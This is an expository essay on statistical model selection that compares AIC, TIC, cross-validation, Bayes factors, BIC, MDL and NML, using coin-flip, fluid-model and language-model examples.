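Chen and colleagues used the rule to choose variables for predicting debris flows, the fast flows of mud and rock that follow typhoons. They first checked it on 19 samples of salty water from oil fields, six of which came from a particular rock unit. They measured six ions, which gave 62 subsets of variables. For each subset, they fitted a logistic regression that gives every sample a probability of belonging to the unit, rescaled the 19 probabilities to add up to one, and computed the entropy. Sixteen subsets tied for the lowest entropy, about 1.7918. Fifteen of them contained both bicarbonate and sulphate, the two ions that an older statistical method had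 also selected.

The tied value is almost exactly the logarithm of six, which is the entropy we would expect if a regression had separated the samples perfectly, giving a probability near one to the six samples from the unit and near zero to the rest. Tseng and Chen also tried a different way of turning the regression into a distribution, and the tied value there was 2.866, which is also what perfect separation would produce. So the entropy in this example probably measures how well the regression fits, and the data affect it through the fitting. The ordinary log loss would have found the same subsets. The rule also has no penalty for needless variables. Before rounding, the top four subsets use five ions each, and the subset with only bicarbonate and sulphate comes last of the sixteen.

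The debris-flow data covered 22 creeks after Typhoon Herb in 1996. The rule selected the shape of the drainage basin, the number of landslides and their area from five candidate variables. An earlier hazard analysis of the same area had also used two of these three. This is encouraging, but having so few candidates makes it a weak test.

Tseng appears to have stopped using the low-entropy rule. His 2008 paper with Caticha returns to using the exact distribution as the reference and does not cite the 2006 paper. *Mathematical and computational modeling in biology at multiple scales* (Tuszynski, Winter and colleagues, 2014), a review that Tseng co-authored, recommends maximising relative entropy in Caticha's sense and does not use the low-entropy rule.

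### Ranking the fluid models against the truth

The oddest thing about the switch to a uniform reference is that the fluid problem did not need it. The exact distribution of a fluid is

P(x) = exp(−βE(x)) / Z,

where x is an arrangement of the atoms, E(x) is its energy and β is one over the temperature in energy units (nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty). Physicists know E. What they can't compute is Z, the sum over every possible arrangement, which makes the probabilities add up to one. They write it as a free energy, F = −(ln Z)/β. Now take any candidate p and expand its relative entropy to the truth:

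D(p || P) = β⟨E⟩ − H(p) − βF,

where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy under p. Collecting the first two terms as βF_U, with F_U = ⟨E⟩ − H(p)/β, gives

D(model || truth) = β(F_U − F).

The unknown F is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare them. If we can compute F_U for each model, we can rank the models by their distance from the truth without knowing the distances themselves. Tseng and Caticha derive this result from their axioms and note that physicists had long used the same rule, called the Bogoliubov variational principle.

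A coin illustrates the cancellation. Suppose we know that heads and tails have weights of 7 and 3 but not what the weights sum to. Averaging log(p/weight) under each model gives −2.215 for the fair coin, −2.303 for a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads, and −1.993 for one with a 0.99 probability. The lowest score is best, so the 0.7 coin, which is the true one, ranks first. Each score is the relative entropy minus ln 10, and because that constant is the same for every model, we can rank them without knowing it. Computing the sum is trivial for two outcomes but infeasible for the possible configurations of the atoms in a flask.

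Entropy appears in the formula with a minus sign, so among models with the same average energy, the one with the highest entropy is closest to the truth. Tseng's rule is wrong because it leaves out the energy and reverses the sign of the entropy.

For hard spheres, F_U is the free energy of the spheres plus the average energy that argon atoms would have in the spheres' positions. Tseng and Caticha computed it for a range of diameters. It rises when the spheres are large, because they crowd each other, and when they are small, because they come so close together that real argon atoms would repel strongly, so the best diameter lies in between. This diameter shrinks as the temperature rises, because faster atoms get closer to one another. Low entropy alone can't give these sensible results.

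This comparison uses D(model || truth). The opposite order, D(truth || model), cannot rank single-diameter hard-sphere models because it is infinite for all of them, since real atoms occasionally come closer together than any fixed diameter allows. The drawback of D(model || truth) is that a model can score fairly well while missing part of the real fluid's behavior.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty relies on the same cancellation. Its target is the original model's distribution multiplied by a function of the reward, and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is unknown but the same for all candidates. In both cases the formula for the target is known up to a constant. Nobody has such a formula for debris flows or for the text people write, so anyone ranking models of those by their distance from the truth has to estimate that distance from samples.

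## The view that models should be ranked by estimated distance from the truth

Engineers who forecast a time series have to decide how many past values to use. Using more always improves the fit to old data, but at some point the forecasts get worse. Problems like this led the statistician Akaike (1973), in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, to propose choosing the model with the highest expected log-likelihood on new data. This is also the model with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, D(truth || model).

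As with the three coin models, D(truth || model) is the model's long-run log loss minus the truth's entropy, which cancels when we compare candidates. We can therefore find out which of two language models predicts English better without knowing how random English is. The comparison doesn't involve a prior either. It depends only on the log loss, which is an average over the true distribution, so we can estimate it from any sample of that distribution. If the candidates were fixed before anyone drew the sample, the estimate is the average log loss on that sample.

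### Why the training loss is too low

The difficulty comes when we fit a model's parameters to the same data we use to rank it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 flips, and we want to compare a fair coin with a coin whose bias is free. The free coin fits best at 0.6, where its log-likelihood is −67.30 nats against −69.31 for the fair coin. Some of this 2.01-nat gain may be due to chance, since the fitted free coin always matches the data at least as well as the fair coin, because 0.5 is one of its possible settings. If the real chance of heads is 0.55, the fitted model's long-run log loss is 0.6933 nats per flip, slightly worse than the fair coin's 0.6931.

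Akaike worked out how large the advantage from fitting is on average. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, gives a clear version of the derivation. Let θ̂ be the fitted parameter and θ\* the best one available, meaning the one closest to the truth. Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of the n training observations and L(θ) for its expected value on n new ones. We know ℓ(θ̂) and want L(θ̂). The difference between them has three parts:

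ℓ(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ\*)] + [ℓ(θ\*) − L(θ\*)] + [L(θ\*) − L(θ̂)].

The middle part averages zero because θ\* does not depend on the sample. The other two are never negative, because we chose the fitted parameter to fit the training data best, and θ\* is the parameter that fits new data best.

With a large sample, both curves look like parabolas near their peaks, and each of these two parts is about

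½ n J (θ̂ − θ\*)²,

where J is the average curvature of the log-probability of one observation. The fitted parameter varies from sample to sample with variance I/(nJ²), where I is the variance of the slope of that log-probability. Substituting this variance gives an average of I/(2J) for each part, or I/J for both together. The sample size has cancelled. With several parameters, I and J are matrices and the expected gap is the trace of IJ⁻¹, the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

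If the model is correct, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution, I and J are equal. Both are then the Fisher information, IJ⁻¹ is the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of parameters, k. So we can estimate the log-likelihood on new data by subtracting k from the log-likelihood on the training data. Akaike's criterion is this estimate times −2:

AIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2k,

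with smaller values better. Shibata notes that the factor of 2 is only a convention.

The steps also require a regular model, in which the data can identify every parameter and J has an inverse. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (Nguyen and Hirose, 2026) points out that factor analysis often violates this condition. Neural networks often violate it too.

For the 100 flips, the free coin ranks first because its AIC is lower, at 136.60 compared with 138.63 for the fair coin. Its log-likelihood is higher by 2.01 nats, or 1.01 after subtracting one for its parameter. The fair coin would have ranked first if there had been 43 to 57 heads.

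*Simplicity in Model Selection* argues that the 2k correction comes from assuming that some hypothesis in the model generated the data, and that it is not a penalty for complexity, as people often take it to be. That seems right, since no step in the derivation depends on simplicity being valuable in itself. The correction subtracts one nat of log-likelihood per parameter because, on average, fitting a parameter exaggerates the model's fit to the old data by half a nat and worsens its fit to new data by another half.

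The theory works well in simulations that compare two models. Gerardos and Ronceray (2025), in *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, simulated a particle moving under a known force plus random kicks. They fitted the force with a rough one-parameter formula and with a polynomial with nine coefficients. The rough formula was more accurate on short trajectories and the polynomial on long ones. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, AIC started to rank the polynomial higher at about the trajectory length where the polynomial became more accurate.

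### Dropping the assumption that the model is correct

It is odd for a criterion that compares approximations to assume that each one is correct. Kei Takeuchi's version, TIC, drops this assumption by estimating I and J separately from the data and subtracting the trace itself. Shibata calculates the trace for a bell curve whose mean and spread are free. If the data follow a bell curve, the trace is 2, the same as the parameter count. If they follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the trace is 3.5, because a few extreme values have a large influence on the fitted spread. If they are spread evenly over an interval, the trace is 1.4.

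The correction can also matter for the coin. Suppose an assistant wrote down every flip twice, so that the 100 records come from only 50 flips. The model wrongly treats the records as independent, and the trace is now 2 even though there is one parameter. Subtracting it reduces the gain from 2.01 nats to 0.01, which leaves almost no case for a biased coin. AIC would still subtract 1. But TIC corrects for the duplication only if the person computing it knows to treat each pair of records as one observation.

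Cross-validation estimates the same quantity by leaving out one observation, fitting the model to the rest, scoring it on the one left out, and repeating this for every observation. For the coin, leaving out a head leaves 59 heads in 99 flips, so the refitted model gives that head a probability of 59/99. A left-out tail gets 39/99 in the same way. The logarithms of these probabilities, summed over all 100 flips, come to −68.32. This is 1.00 nats better than the fair coin, compared with 1.01 by AIC's estimate.

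Stone (1977) explained this agreement in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showing that in large samples the cross-validated score equals the training log-likelihood minus the same trace, and so minus the parameter count if the model is true. Shibata extended the result, showing that cross-validation is equivalent to TIC whether or not the model is true. De Leeuw (2011), in a commentary that shares its title with Akaike's paper, considers cross-validation by far the most natural justification for AIC. He describes Akaike's paper as one of ideas, with a partly heuristic argument that Akaike and his students later made rigorous.

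TIC needs one fit, while leaving out each observation in turn needs n, so nobody does this with a large language model. Engineers usually split the data once, train on one part and score on the other. This requires neither a correct model nor a regular one, because the derivation above plays no role. The held-out log loss is an average over new data, which is what we wanted in the first place. (The new data do have to be new. If the assistant's duplicate records end up on both sides of the split, the score is too good.)

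Comparing models on new data gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.6 and we compare the fitted model with the fair coin on new flips. The fitted model gains 0.182 nats on every head and loses 0.223 on every tail, for an average gain of 0.020. That average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 390 new flips.

Shibata also covers models not fitted by maximum likelihood. Many people add a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, which makes the parameters less sensitive to noise in the data. His criterion, RIC, includes the penalty's curvature in J, which lowers the trace, so a tightly held parameter counts for less than one nat. In his test on 100 noisy points from a smooth curve, AIC and TIC both chose a fifth-degree polynomial, while RIC chose a fourth-degree one with a small penalty.

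### The useless parameter that AIC keeps

An unbiased estimate can still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the coin is in fact fair, so that the free bias is useless. In large samples, twice the gain in log-likelihood from a useless parameter follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of Z² when Z is a standard normal variable. AIC keeps the parameter if the gain is more than 1 nat. As Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, spells out, the probability of this is

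P(½Z² > 1) = P(|Z| > 1.414) = 0.157,

or about 16%. For exactly 100 flips it is 13%, because the number of heads has to be whole. More data will not push the probability towards zero, since n does not appear in the formula. *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* points out how close this is to an ordinary likelihood ratio test. In effect, AIC tests each extra parameter at a significance level of 16% instead of the usual 5%.

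The problem gets worse when there are many parameters to try. With ten independent useless parameters, the chance that at least one looks worth adding is 82%. Gerardos and Ronceray searched libraries of possible terms for the equations that had generated their simulated data, and AIC kept adding superfluous terms however long the trajectories were. Sevenfold cross-validation did the same, so the problem is not specific to AIC. Gerardos and Ronceray propose a penalty of ln(n₀/p) nats per parameter, where n₀ is the number of terms in the library and p is the error rate the user will accept. With ten terms and p = 0.001, the penalty is 9.2 nats per parameter, compared with one nat under AIC. With enough data, their method nearly always recovered the exact equations.

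Shibata thinks this should not much worry someone who holds Akaike's view. He regards a model as an approximation to reality, and finding the true model is a sensible goal only if the truth is simple and one of the candidates contains it. When the selected model does include a useless parameter, the harm to predictions is small, an average total of about 1.8 nats over n new observations. That total is the same whether n is a hundred or a million, so the harm per observation shrinks towards zero as n grows.

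He also argues in favor of AIC's penalty. If infinitely many variables affect the outcome, most of them only slightly, then every finite model leaves something out. In that case, and under some further conditions, choosing by AIC gives the lowest prediction error that any choice among the models can achieve as the sample grows, and no other fixed penalty per parameter always does so. If a simple model is true, a penalty that grows with the sample size, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), eventually selects it, but Shibata warns that such a penalty increases the error of the resulting estimates.

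The disagreement is mostly about the goal. AIC can often be used to search a large library for a model that predicts well, though the results can be hard to accept, but it should not be used this way to find out which forces act on a particle. De Leeuw recounts how Akaike reanalysed a time series that Peter Whittle had modelled with 4 past values after a sequence of likelihood ratio tests. Using AIC, Akaike selected a model with 65. He took this as dramatic evidence that sequences of tests mislead people, but a reader who distrusts AIC could as easily take it as evidence against AIC.

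### Why score with the logarithm?

All of this assumes that relative entropy is the right distance. Akaike gave little justification for it. He considered functions of the ratio between the model's probability and the true one, showed that a wide class of them reduce to the Fisher information for models close to the truth, and chose the logarithm. De Leeuw finds that choice somewhat mysterious, though he likes the result, partly because the total distance for independent observations is the sum of their individual distances.

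A better reason comes from how forecasts are scored. A score is strictly proper if forecasters can maximize their expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. It is local if it depends only on the probability they gave to what happened. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) proved that, among smooth scores, only the logarithm has both properties, apart from a choice of scale and an added term that the forecast can't affect.

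The proof is short for three outcomes. Let the forecaster receive s(qᵢ) when outcome i happens, where qᵢ is the probability they reported for it. If they believe p, their expected score is Σ pᵢ s(qᵢ). For this to peak at q = p among forecasts that sum to one, the quantity

pᵢ s′(pᵢ)

must be the same for all three outcomes. Now keep p₁ fixed and move some probability from the third outcome to the second. The quantity for the first outcome has not changed, so the quantity for the second can't have changed either, even though p₂ has. Hence p s′(p) is a constant, A, and s(p) = A log p + B.

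Bernardo's argument for the logarithmic score fails with only two outcomes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which makes every score local. With three or more, the expected difference between the log score of a forecaster who knows the truth and that of one who honestly reports the model's probabilities is D(truth || model), in that order. Shore and Johnson also derived the logarithm, but from requirements on updating beliefs. Bernardo's argument needs no prior over outcomes and applies directly to a finished model.

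The argument depends on locality, and a later web note, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, concedes that locality is harder to motivate than honesty. The best-known alternative to the log score is the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes. It is strictly proper but not local. If two forecasters both gave 50% to what happened, they get the same log score, but their Brier scores also depend on how each of them divided the other 50%.

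If we drop locality, the truth still ranks first under any strictly proper score, but the order of the imperfect models depends on which score we use. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. Model A gives them 60%, 39.99% and 0.01%, and model B gives them 50%, 49% and 1%. Model B is closer in relative entropy, at 0.020 nats against 0.036, because A gives the rare outcome a hundredth of its true probability. Model A is closer under the Brier score, where its expected penalty exceeds the truth's by 0.0002, against 0.02 for B. Most people would want B if the rare outcome is a reactor failure, but they may well prefer A if it is an unusual spelling, and no theorem about scores shows that preference to be wrong.

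Giving up the log score may also mean losing a connection to Bayes' rule. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) considers people who choose new beliefs by minimising the inaccuracy that their old beliefs lead them to expect. This gives Bayes' rule with the log score but not with the Brier score. The post also points out that the basic log score is not strictly proper. A person paid only by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome would do best to give every outcome a probability of 1, so the score rewards honesty only if something else forces the probabilities to add up to 1.

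### The same outcomes, from the same source

The truth's entropy cancels only if every candidate predicts the same quantity in the same units. Stone therefore requires all probability densities to refer to one common measure. If one model predicts lengths in metres and another in centimetres, their log losses differ by ln 100, or 4.6 nats per observation, even when their predictions are equivalent. *RobustiPy*, a paper on a statistics package, gives users a stricter rule that AIC values should be compared only between models with the same response variable, sample and likelihood family. The theory does not require the same family, provided that all the likelihoods keep their constants.

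Comparisons of language models easily break the rule, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average log loss of 2.0 nats per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average of 2.3. The first model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is 500 nats, or 0.50 per byte, while the second model's is 460 nats, or 0.46 per byte. The per-byte comparison is more reliable because the passage has the same number of bytes for both models.

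The truth in D(truth || model) is just the distribution that the sample came from. Suppose model A has a log loss of 0.60 nats per byte on prose and 0.40 on computer code, and model B has 0.65 and 0.30. On a sample that is four-fifths prose, A has the lower average loss, 0.56 against 0.58. On an even mixture, B has the lower loss, 0.475 against 0.50. Each ranking is correct for its mixture, and a larger sample of that mixture would confirm it. Akaike's view removes the need for a prior, but someone still has to decide which data the models should predict.

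## The view that models should be ranked by evidence or code length

Akaike's criterion fits the parameters first and then corrects the score for the fitting. A Bayesian can skip the fitting by treating the coin with a free bias as a model class, a set that contains one distribution for every chance of heads, and asking what probability the whole class gives to the data. That probability is the evidence,

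evidence = ∫ p(data | θ) w(θ) dθ,

where w is a prior over the parameters. As O'Hagan (1995) explains, multiplying someone's earlier odds between two classes by the Bayes factor, the ratio of their evidence, gives the new odds, so it represents the weight of the data alone.

A fair coin has no free parameters, so its evidence is just its likelihood. The same is true of any model once its training is over. If we rank a finite list of trained models on data not used to train them, ranking by evidence gives the same order as ranking by log loss, and we don't need a prior over parameters. The Bayesian view differs from Akaike's only when the parameters are still free.

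### Sixty heads in a hundred flips

AIC preferred the free coin on this data. To compute the Bayes factor, we need the probability of the observed sequence under each class. For the fair coin it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.89 × 10⁻³¹. For the free coin with a uniform prior it is

∫ θ⁶⁰ (1 − θ)⁴⁰ dθ = 60! × 40! / 101! = 7.20 × 10⁻³¹,

so the Bayes factor favours the fair coin by 1.10 to 1.

Now suppose someone expects coins to be roughly fair and uses the Beta(10,10) prior, which is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)⁹ and puts about 95% of its probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The evidence becomes

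(69! × 49! / 119!) × 19! / (9! × 9!) = 1.72 × 10⁻³⁰,

which favours the free coin by 2.19 to 1. The uniform prior does worse because it spends much of its probability on biases like 0.1 and 0.9, under which 60 heads would be almost impossible.

Neither result is strong. Raftery (1996) gives a scale on which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". A bad prior can easily hide a real bias, but it will rarely produce strong evidence for a bias that doesn't exist. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that if the coin is fair, the chance that a rival class beats the fair-coin model by a factor of B or more is at most 1/B, whatever the rival's prior. This is because the ratio of the rival's probability to the fair coin's, averaged over data from the fair coin, is the sum of the rival's probabilities, which is 1, and a positive quantity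 that averages 1 can't often be large. A factor of 2.19 or more could occur as often as 46% of the time, but a factor of 100 or more at most 1% of the time.

### What large samples do to the prior

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, worked out which parts of the evidence matter when there is a lot of data. The derivation below uses the Laplace approximation. With many observations the likelihood has a narrow peak at the fitted value θ̂, and the prior hardly changes across the peak, so we can replace w(θ) with w(θ̂). The log-likelihood near the peak is roughly a parabola with curvature nJ, as in the derivation of AIC. The evidence is then approximately

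exp(ℓ(θ̂)) × w(θ̂) × ∫ exp(−½ nJ(θ − θ̂)²) dθ = exp(ℓ(θ̂)) × w(θ̂) × √(2π/(nJ)).

Taking logarithms gives

ln evidence ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½ ln n + [ln w(θ̂) + ½ ln(2π/J)].

With k parameters the penalty is (k/2) ln n, and the bracket contains the determinant of the matrix J. The prior appears only in the bracket, which does not grow with n. Schwarz drops it, and what remains, multiplied by −2, is the Bayesian information criterion:

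BIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + k ln n.

This works only for regular models. In singular models, a number called the learning coefficient replaces k/2, as Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) explain in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*.

For the 100 flips, BIC penalizes the free coin by ln 100, or 4.61, for its parameter. Twice its gain in log-likelihood is only 4.03, so BIC ranks the fair coin higher, though one more head would have reversed the ranking.

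Schwarz argued that the criterion is valid outside Bayesian statistics because its leading terms don't depend on the prior. That is true for large samples, but 100 flips isn't large enough here. The bracket is about 0.21 nats for the uniform prior and 1.10 for Beta(10,10), and BIC's margin is only 0.29 nats, so the terms that BIC drops can decide the result. Setting the bracket to zero is also equivalent to using a prior whose density at θ̂ is √(J/2π), which is 0.81 here. With 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the gain is 20.1 nats and the penalty 3.5, so the fair coin is rejected under either prior, although the two priors still differ by about 0.9 nats.

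### Lindley's paradox and improper priors

Sixty heads in 100 flips is two standard deviations above the fair coin's average of 50, which is close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Suppose we collect more data and the result stays two standard deviations above average. With the uniform prior, the Bayes factor favours the fair coin by 10.8 to 1 at 5,100 heads in 10,000 flips, and by 108 to 1 at 501,000 heads in a million. A significance test gives about the same evidence against the fair coin each time, and AIC still favours the free coin. This conflict is called Lindley's paradox, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957.

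The disagreement comes from the width of the prior, which the test ignores. With a million flips, the only biases that fit much better than 0.5 lie within about 0.001 of 0.501, and the uniform prior gives that range very little probability. If someone expected a small bias and used a uniform prior between 0.49 and 0.51, 5,100 heads in 10,000 flips would favour the free coin by 2.3 to 1. The "evidence for the fair coin" is therefore evidence against a particular prior about unfair coins.

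A wide enough prior can make the evidence favour the fair coin over the free coin on almost any data. We can describe a coin by its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which can be any number, positive or negative. If a prior makes all log-odds between −1 and 1 equally likely (chances of heads from 27% to 73%), the original 60 heads favour the free coin by 1.9 to 1. If the range is −10 to 10, the same 60 heads favour the fair coin by 5.2 to 1, and if it is −1,000 to 1,000, by about 520 to 1.

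A prior that is uniform over all log-odds is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. People often use improper priors to estimate a parameter, which is harmless because any constant c multiplying the prior cancels. In a Bayes factor, c doesn't cancel if only one of the classes has it. The free coin's evidence is then c × 3.03 × 10⁻³⁰, so we can get any Bayes factor we like by choosing c.

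One remedy is to use the first few observations to turn the improper prior into a proper one and then compare the classes on the rest. For the coin, this takes at least one head and one tail. If the first two flips were one of each, the other 98 favour the fair coin by 1.04 to 1. If four heads came before the first tail, the remaining 95 favour it by 2.1 to 1, although the full set still has 60 heads and 40 tails. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, replace the logarithm with a score that does not change when someone multiplies the prior by a constant. They show that this typically still finds the true model in the long run. But the new score is not a log loss, so it no longer has the same connection with relative entropy.

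### Codes instead of beliefs

Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, an idea he called minimum description length (MDL). Any probability distribution over data sets has a matching code that encodes the data in about −log₂ p(data) bits, so the model class with the highest evidence, p(data), also gives the shortest code.

The fair coin's code takes 100 bits for the 100 flips. A code for a coin with a 60% chance of heads takes only 97.1, but the receiver has to know which code the sender used. Rissanen's original answer was a two-part message that gives the parameter first and then the data. If the sender can choose any whole percentage from 0 to 100, naming one takes 6.7 bits and the total is 103.8. If the choices are 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the total is 100.3. If they are just 40%, 50% and 60%, it is 98.7, which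 is shorter than the fair coin's code. Grünwald acknowledges in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that a hypothesis can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

Prequential coding avoids sending the parameter. The sender encodes each flip with a probability estimated from the earlier flips, and the receiver can work out the same estimate. The total length is the sum of the log losses. The sender can't use the plain frequency of heads as the estimate, because if the first two flips were tails, heads would get a probability of zero and a head on the third flip would need an infinitely long code. Laplace's rule avoids this by starting the count with one head and one tail. The estimation rule now includes the prior. Laplace's rule gives exactly the same total as the evidence under a uniform prior, while starting with ten of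 each gives the Beta(10,10) result, and the free coin again ranks first.

This also explains why BIC's penalty grows with the sample size and AIC's doesn't. The length of a prequential code includes the loss from every prediction made while learning, including the poor ones at the start. After i coin flips, the error in the fitted bias adds about 1/(2i) nats to the code length for the next flip, which totals roughly ½ ln n over n flips. Akaike considered only how well the model will predict once the learning is over.

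### Normalised maximum likelihood

The strongest attempt to do without a prior is normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987 and Rissanen later promoted as the purest form of MDL. For each possible data set, NML takes the probability assigned by the member of the class that fits that data set best. These probabilities add up to more than one, so NML divides each by their sum.

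For two flips, the coin that best fits each sequence gives it a probability of 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails and ¼ for each mixed sequence. These sum to 2.5, and dividing by the sum gives NML probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The code for every sequence is then exactly ln 2.5 nats longer than it would have been if we had known the best-fitting coin in advance. Any other distribution must give at least one sequence a lower probability, and so a longer code. NML therefore minimises the largest possible excess, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) calls the code's regret. We need no prior over parameters for this argument, and we don't have to assume that any member of the class is true. The result is the same whether we describe the coins by chance of heads or by log-odds.

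For 100 flips the sum is about 13.2, so the free coin's penalty is ln 13.2, or 2.58 nats, which exceeds its gain of 2.01 nats. Grünwald interprets this penalty as roughly the logarithm of the number of distributions in the class that can be distinguished using the data. The table compares the resulting code with the others. The fair coin's code takes 100 bits, so any class with a shorter code ranks above it.

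| Code for the free coin | Length in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 100.1 | Fair coin, 1.10 to 1 |
| Beta(10,10) prior | 98.9 | Free coin, 2.19 to 1 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 100.7 | Fair coin, 1.68 to 1 |
| BIC's approximation | 100.4 | Fair coin, 1.34 to 1 |
| NML | 100.8 | Fair coin, 1.76 to 1 |

Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information (or of its determinant, when there are several parameters). Using it gives a result close to NML's, and Grünwald and Roos explain that the two results become indistinguishable in large samples for models like this one. So NML behaves much like a Bayesian method whose prior comes from the model class rather than from anyone's beliefs. I think that is a real achievement where it works, because two people who agree on the class and the sample size must get the same answer.

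It doesn't work for one of the most common models in statistics. Suppose the observations follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean. The density of the sample mean at its own centre is √n/(σ√(2π)), wherever the centre is. NML has to add up this same height over every value the sample mean could take. For sample means between a and b, the total is

(b − a) √n / (σ√(2π)),

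and for an unrestricted mean it is infinite.

The obvious repair is to restrict the range of sample means, but the choice of range can then decide the ranking. Suppose we have 100 observations with σ = 1 and a sample mean of 0.3. Fitting the mean instead of fixing it at zero raises the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats. If we allow sample means between −1 and 1, the penalty is 2.08 nats, and the model with the fitted mean ranks higher. If we allow −1,000 to 1,000, the penalty is 8.98 nats, and it ranks lower. Lindley's paradox involves the same dependence on width.

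Rissanen tried encoding the range as part of the message, and later normalising a second time. Grünwald admits that both methods still favour some regions over others, and that with the second normalisation the code length depends on where zero is on the scale. A more general repair is to multiply each likelihood by a luckiness function, a weight that depends on the parameter. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) uses such weights when the integral diverges, and *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) notes that the resulting complexity measure depends on the weight the user picks.

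Grünwald and Roos insist that a luckiness function isn't a prior. It need not add up to one, and it represents a hope about which data will be easy to predict rather than a belief about which parameters are true. Someone could favour small models because they predict well from little data while being almost sure that a larger one is correct. This is a fair distinction about what the weights mean, but it doesn't change the ranking, which still depends on a weighting that did not come from the data. They agree that the choice of weighting is often partly subjective, though they prefer a uniform weight when the sum is finite, and otherwise a weight based on the first few observations.

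A long list of classes also needs a weighting. Grünwald imagines splitting a huge class into separate classes with one distribution each. These classes have no NML penalty, so the winner is whichever one happens to give the observed data a probability of 1. To prevent this, the code must also include a label for the class it uses, and the lengths of these labels amount to a prior over the classes.

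NML is also hard to apply to deep networks in practice, because it would require finding the best-fitting network for every possible data set. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore uses prequential coding instead. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) also treats the prequential code as a form of description length, and notes that it depends on choosing a suitable estimator.

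### The shortest program

People choose different model classes and weights, and one response is to allow every pattern that a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. A string made of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 has a very short program. For 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole sequence.

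The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. By the invariance theorem, the shortest lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for all data, because a program in one language will run in the other if we put an interpreter in front of it.

The constant can still be much larger than the differences we want to measure. The codes for our 100 flips differ by a bit or two, while a realistic interpreter takes thousands of bits. Suppose the constant is 1,000 bits. A coin with a 60% chance of heads saves only 0.029 bits per flip compared with a fair one, so the saving would exceed the constant only after about 34,000 flips. We could also design a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints any sequence we choose. Choosing the machine is in effect choosing a prior over programs,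 and the theorem guarantees only that enough data will outweigh it. Grünwald adds that no program can find the shortest program for every data set, so practical versions of MDL return to restricted classes.

### Finding the true class or predicting well

BIC penalises each parameter by ½ ln n nats and AIC by 1, so with eight or more observations BIC tends to select smaller models than AIC. Schwarz argued that AIC cannot be optimal in large samples under his assumptions, which include that one of the classes is true and that the goal is to identify it. His argument therefore doesn't contradict Shibata's result about prediction.

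If the coin is fair, BIC selects the model with an unneeded bias parameter 3.5% of the time with 100 flips and about 0.02% of the time with a million, while AIC's rate stays near 16%. BIC is consistent in regular models, meaning that the probability that it selects the smallest class containing the true distribution approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The drawback is that BIC can miss a bias that is real but small. With a million flips, it chooses the free coin only if the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 6.9 nats. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.50186. Over the next million flips, the fair coin then loses 6.9 nats, and the free coin, once fitted, loses about half a nat. BIC chooses the fair coin half the time, and AIC only about 1% of the time. More data doesn't remove the problem, because at any larger n some smaller bias is right at BIC's threshold, and the loss there grows like ½ ln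 n. The loss per flip is tiny, but BIC's worst-case total loss grows without limit, while AIC's does not.

Any criterion of this type has the same problem as BIC, because it can only stop adding useless parameters if its threshold keeps rising, and a rising threshold misses larger and larger total losses. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that in regression, any consistent criterion has a worst-case prediction error that shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate. Bayesian model averaging doesn't reach the best rate either.

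BIC also has problems when every class is wrong. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models for which BIC almost surely ends up choosing the smaller model although the larger predicts better. Nguyen and Hirose consider classes that come equally close to the truth but have different best distributions. The difference between their log-likelihoods then typically fluctuates by an amount of order √n, which soon becomes much larger than a penalty of order ln n, so BIC may never settle on the smaller class.

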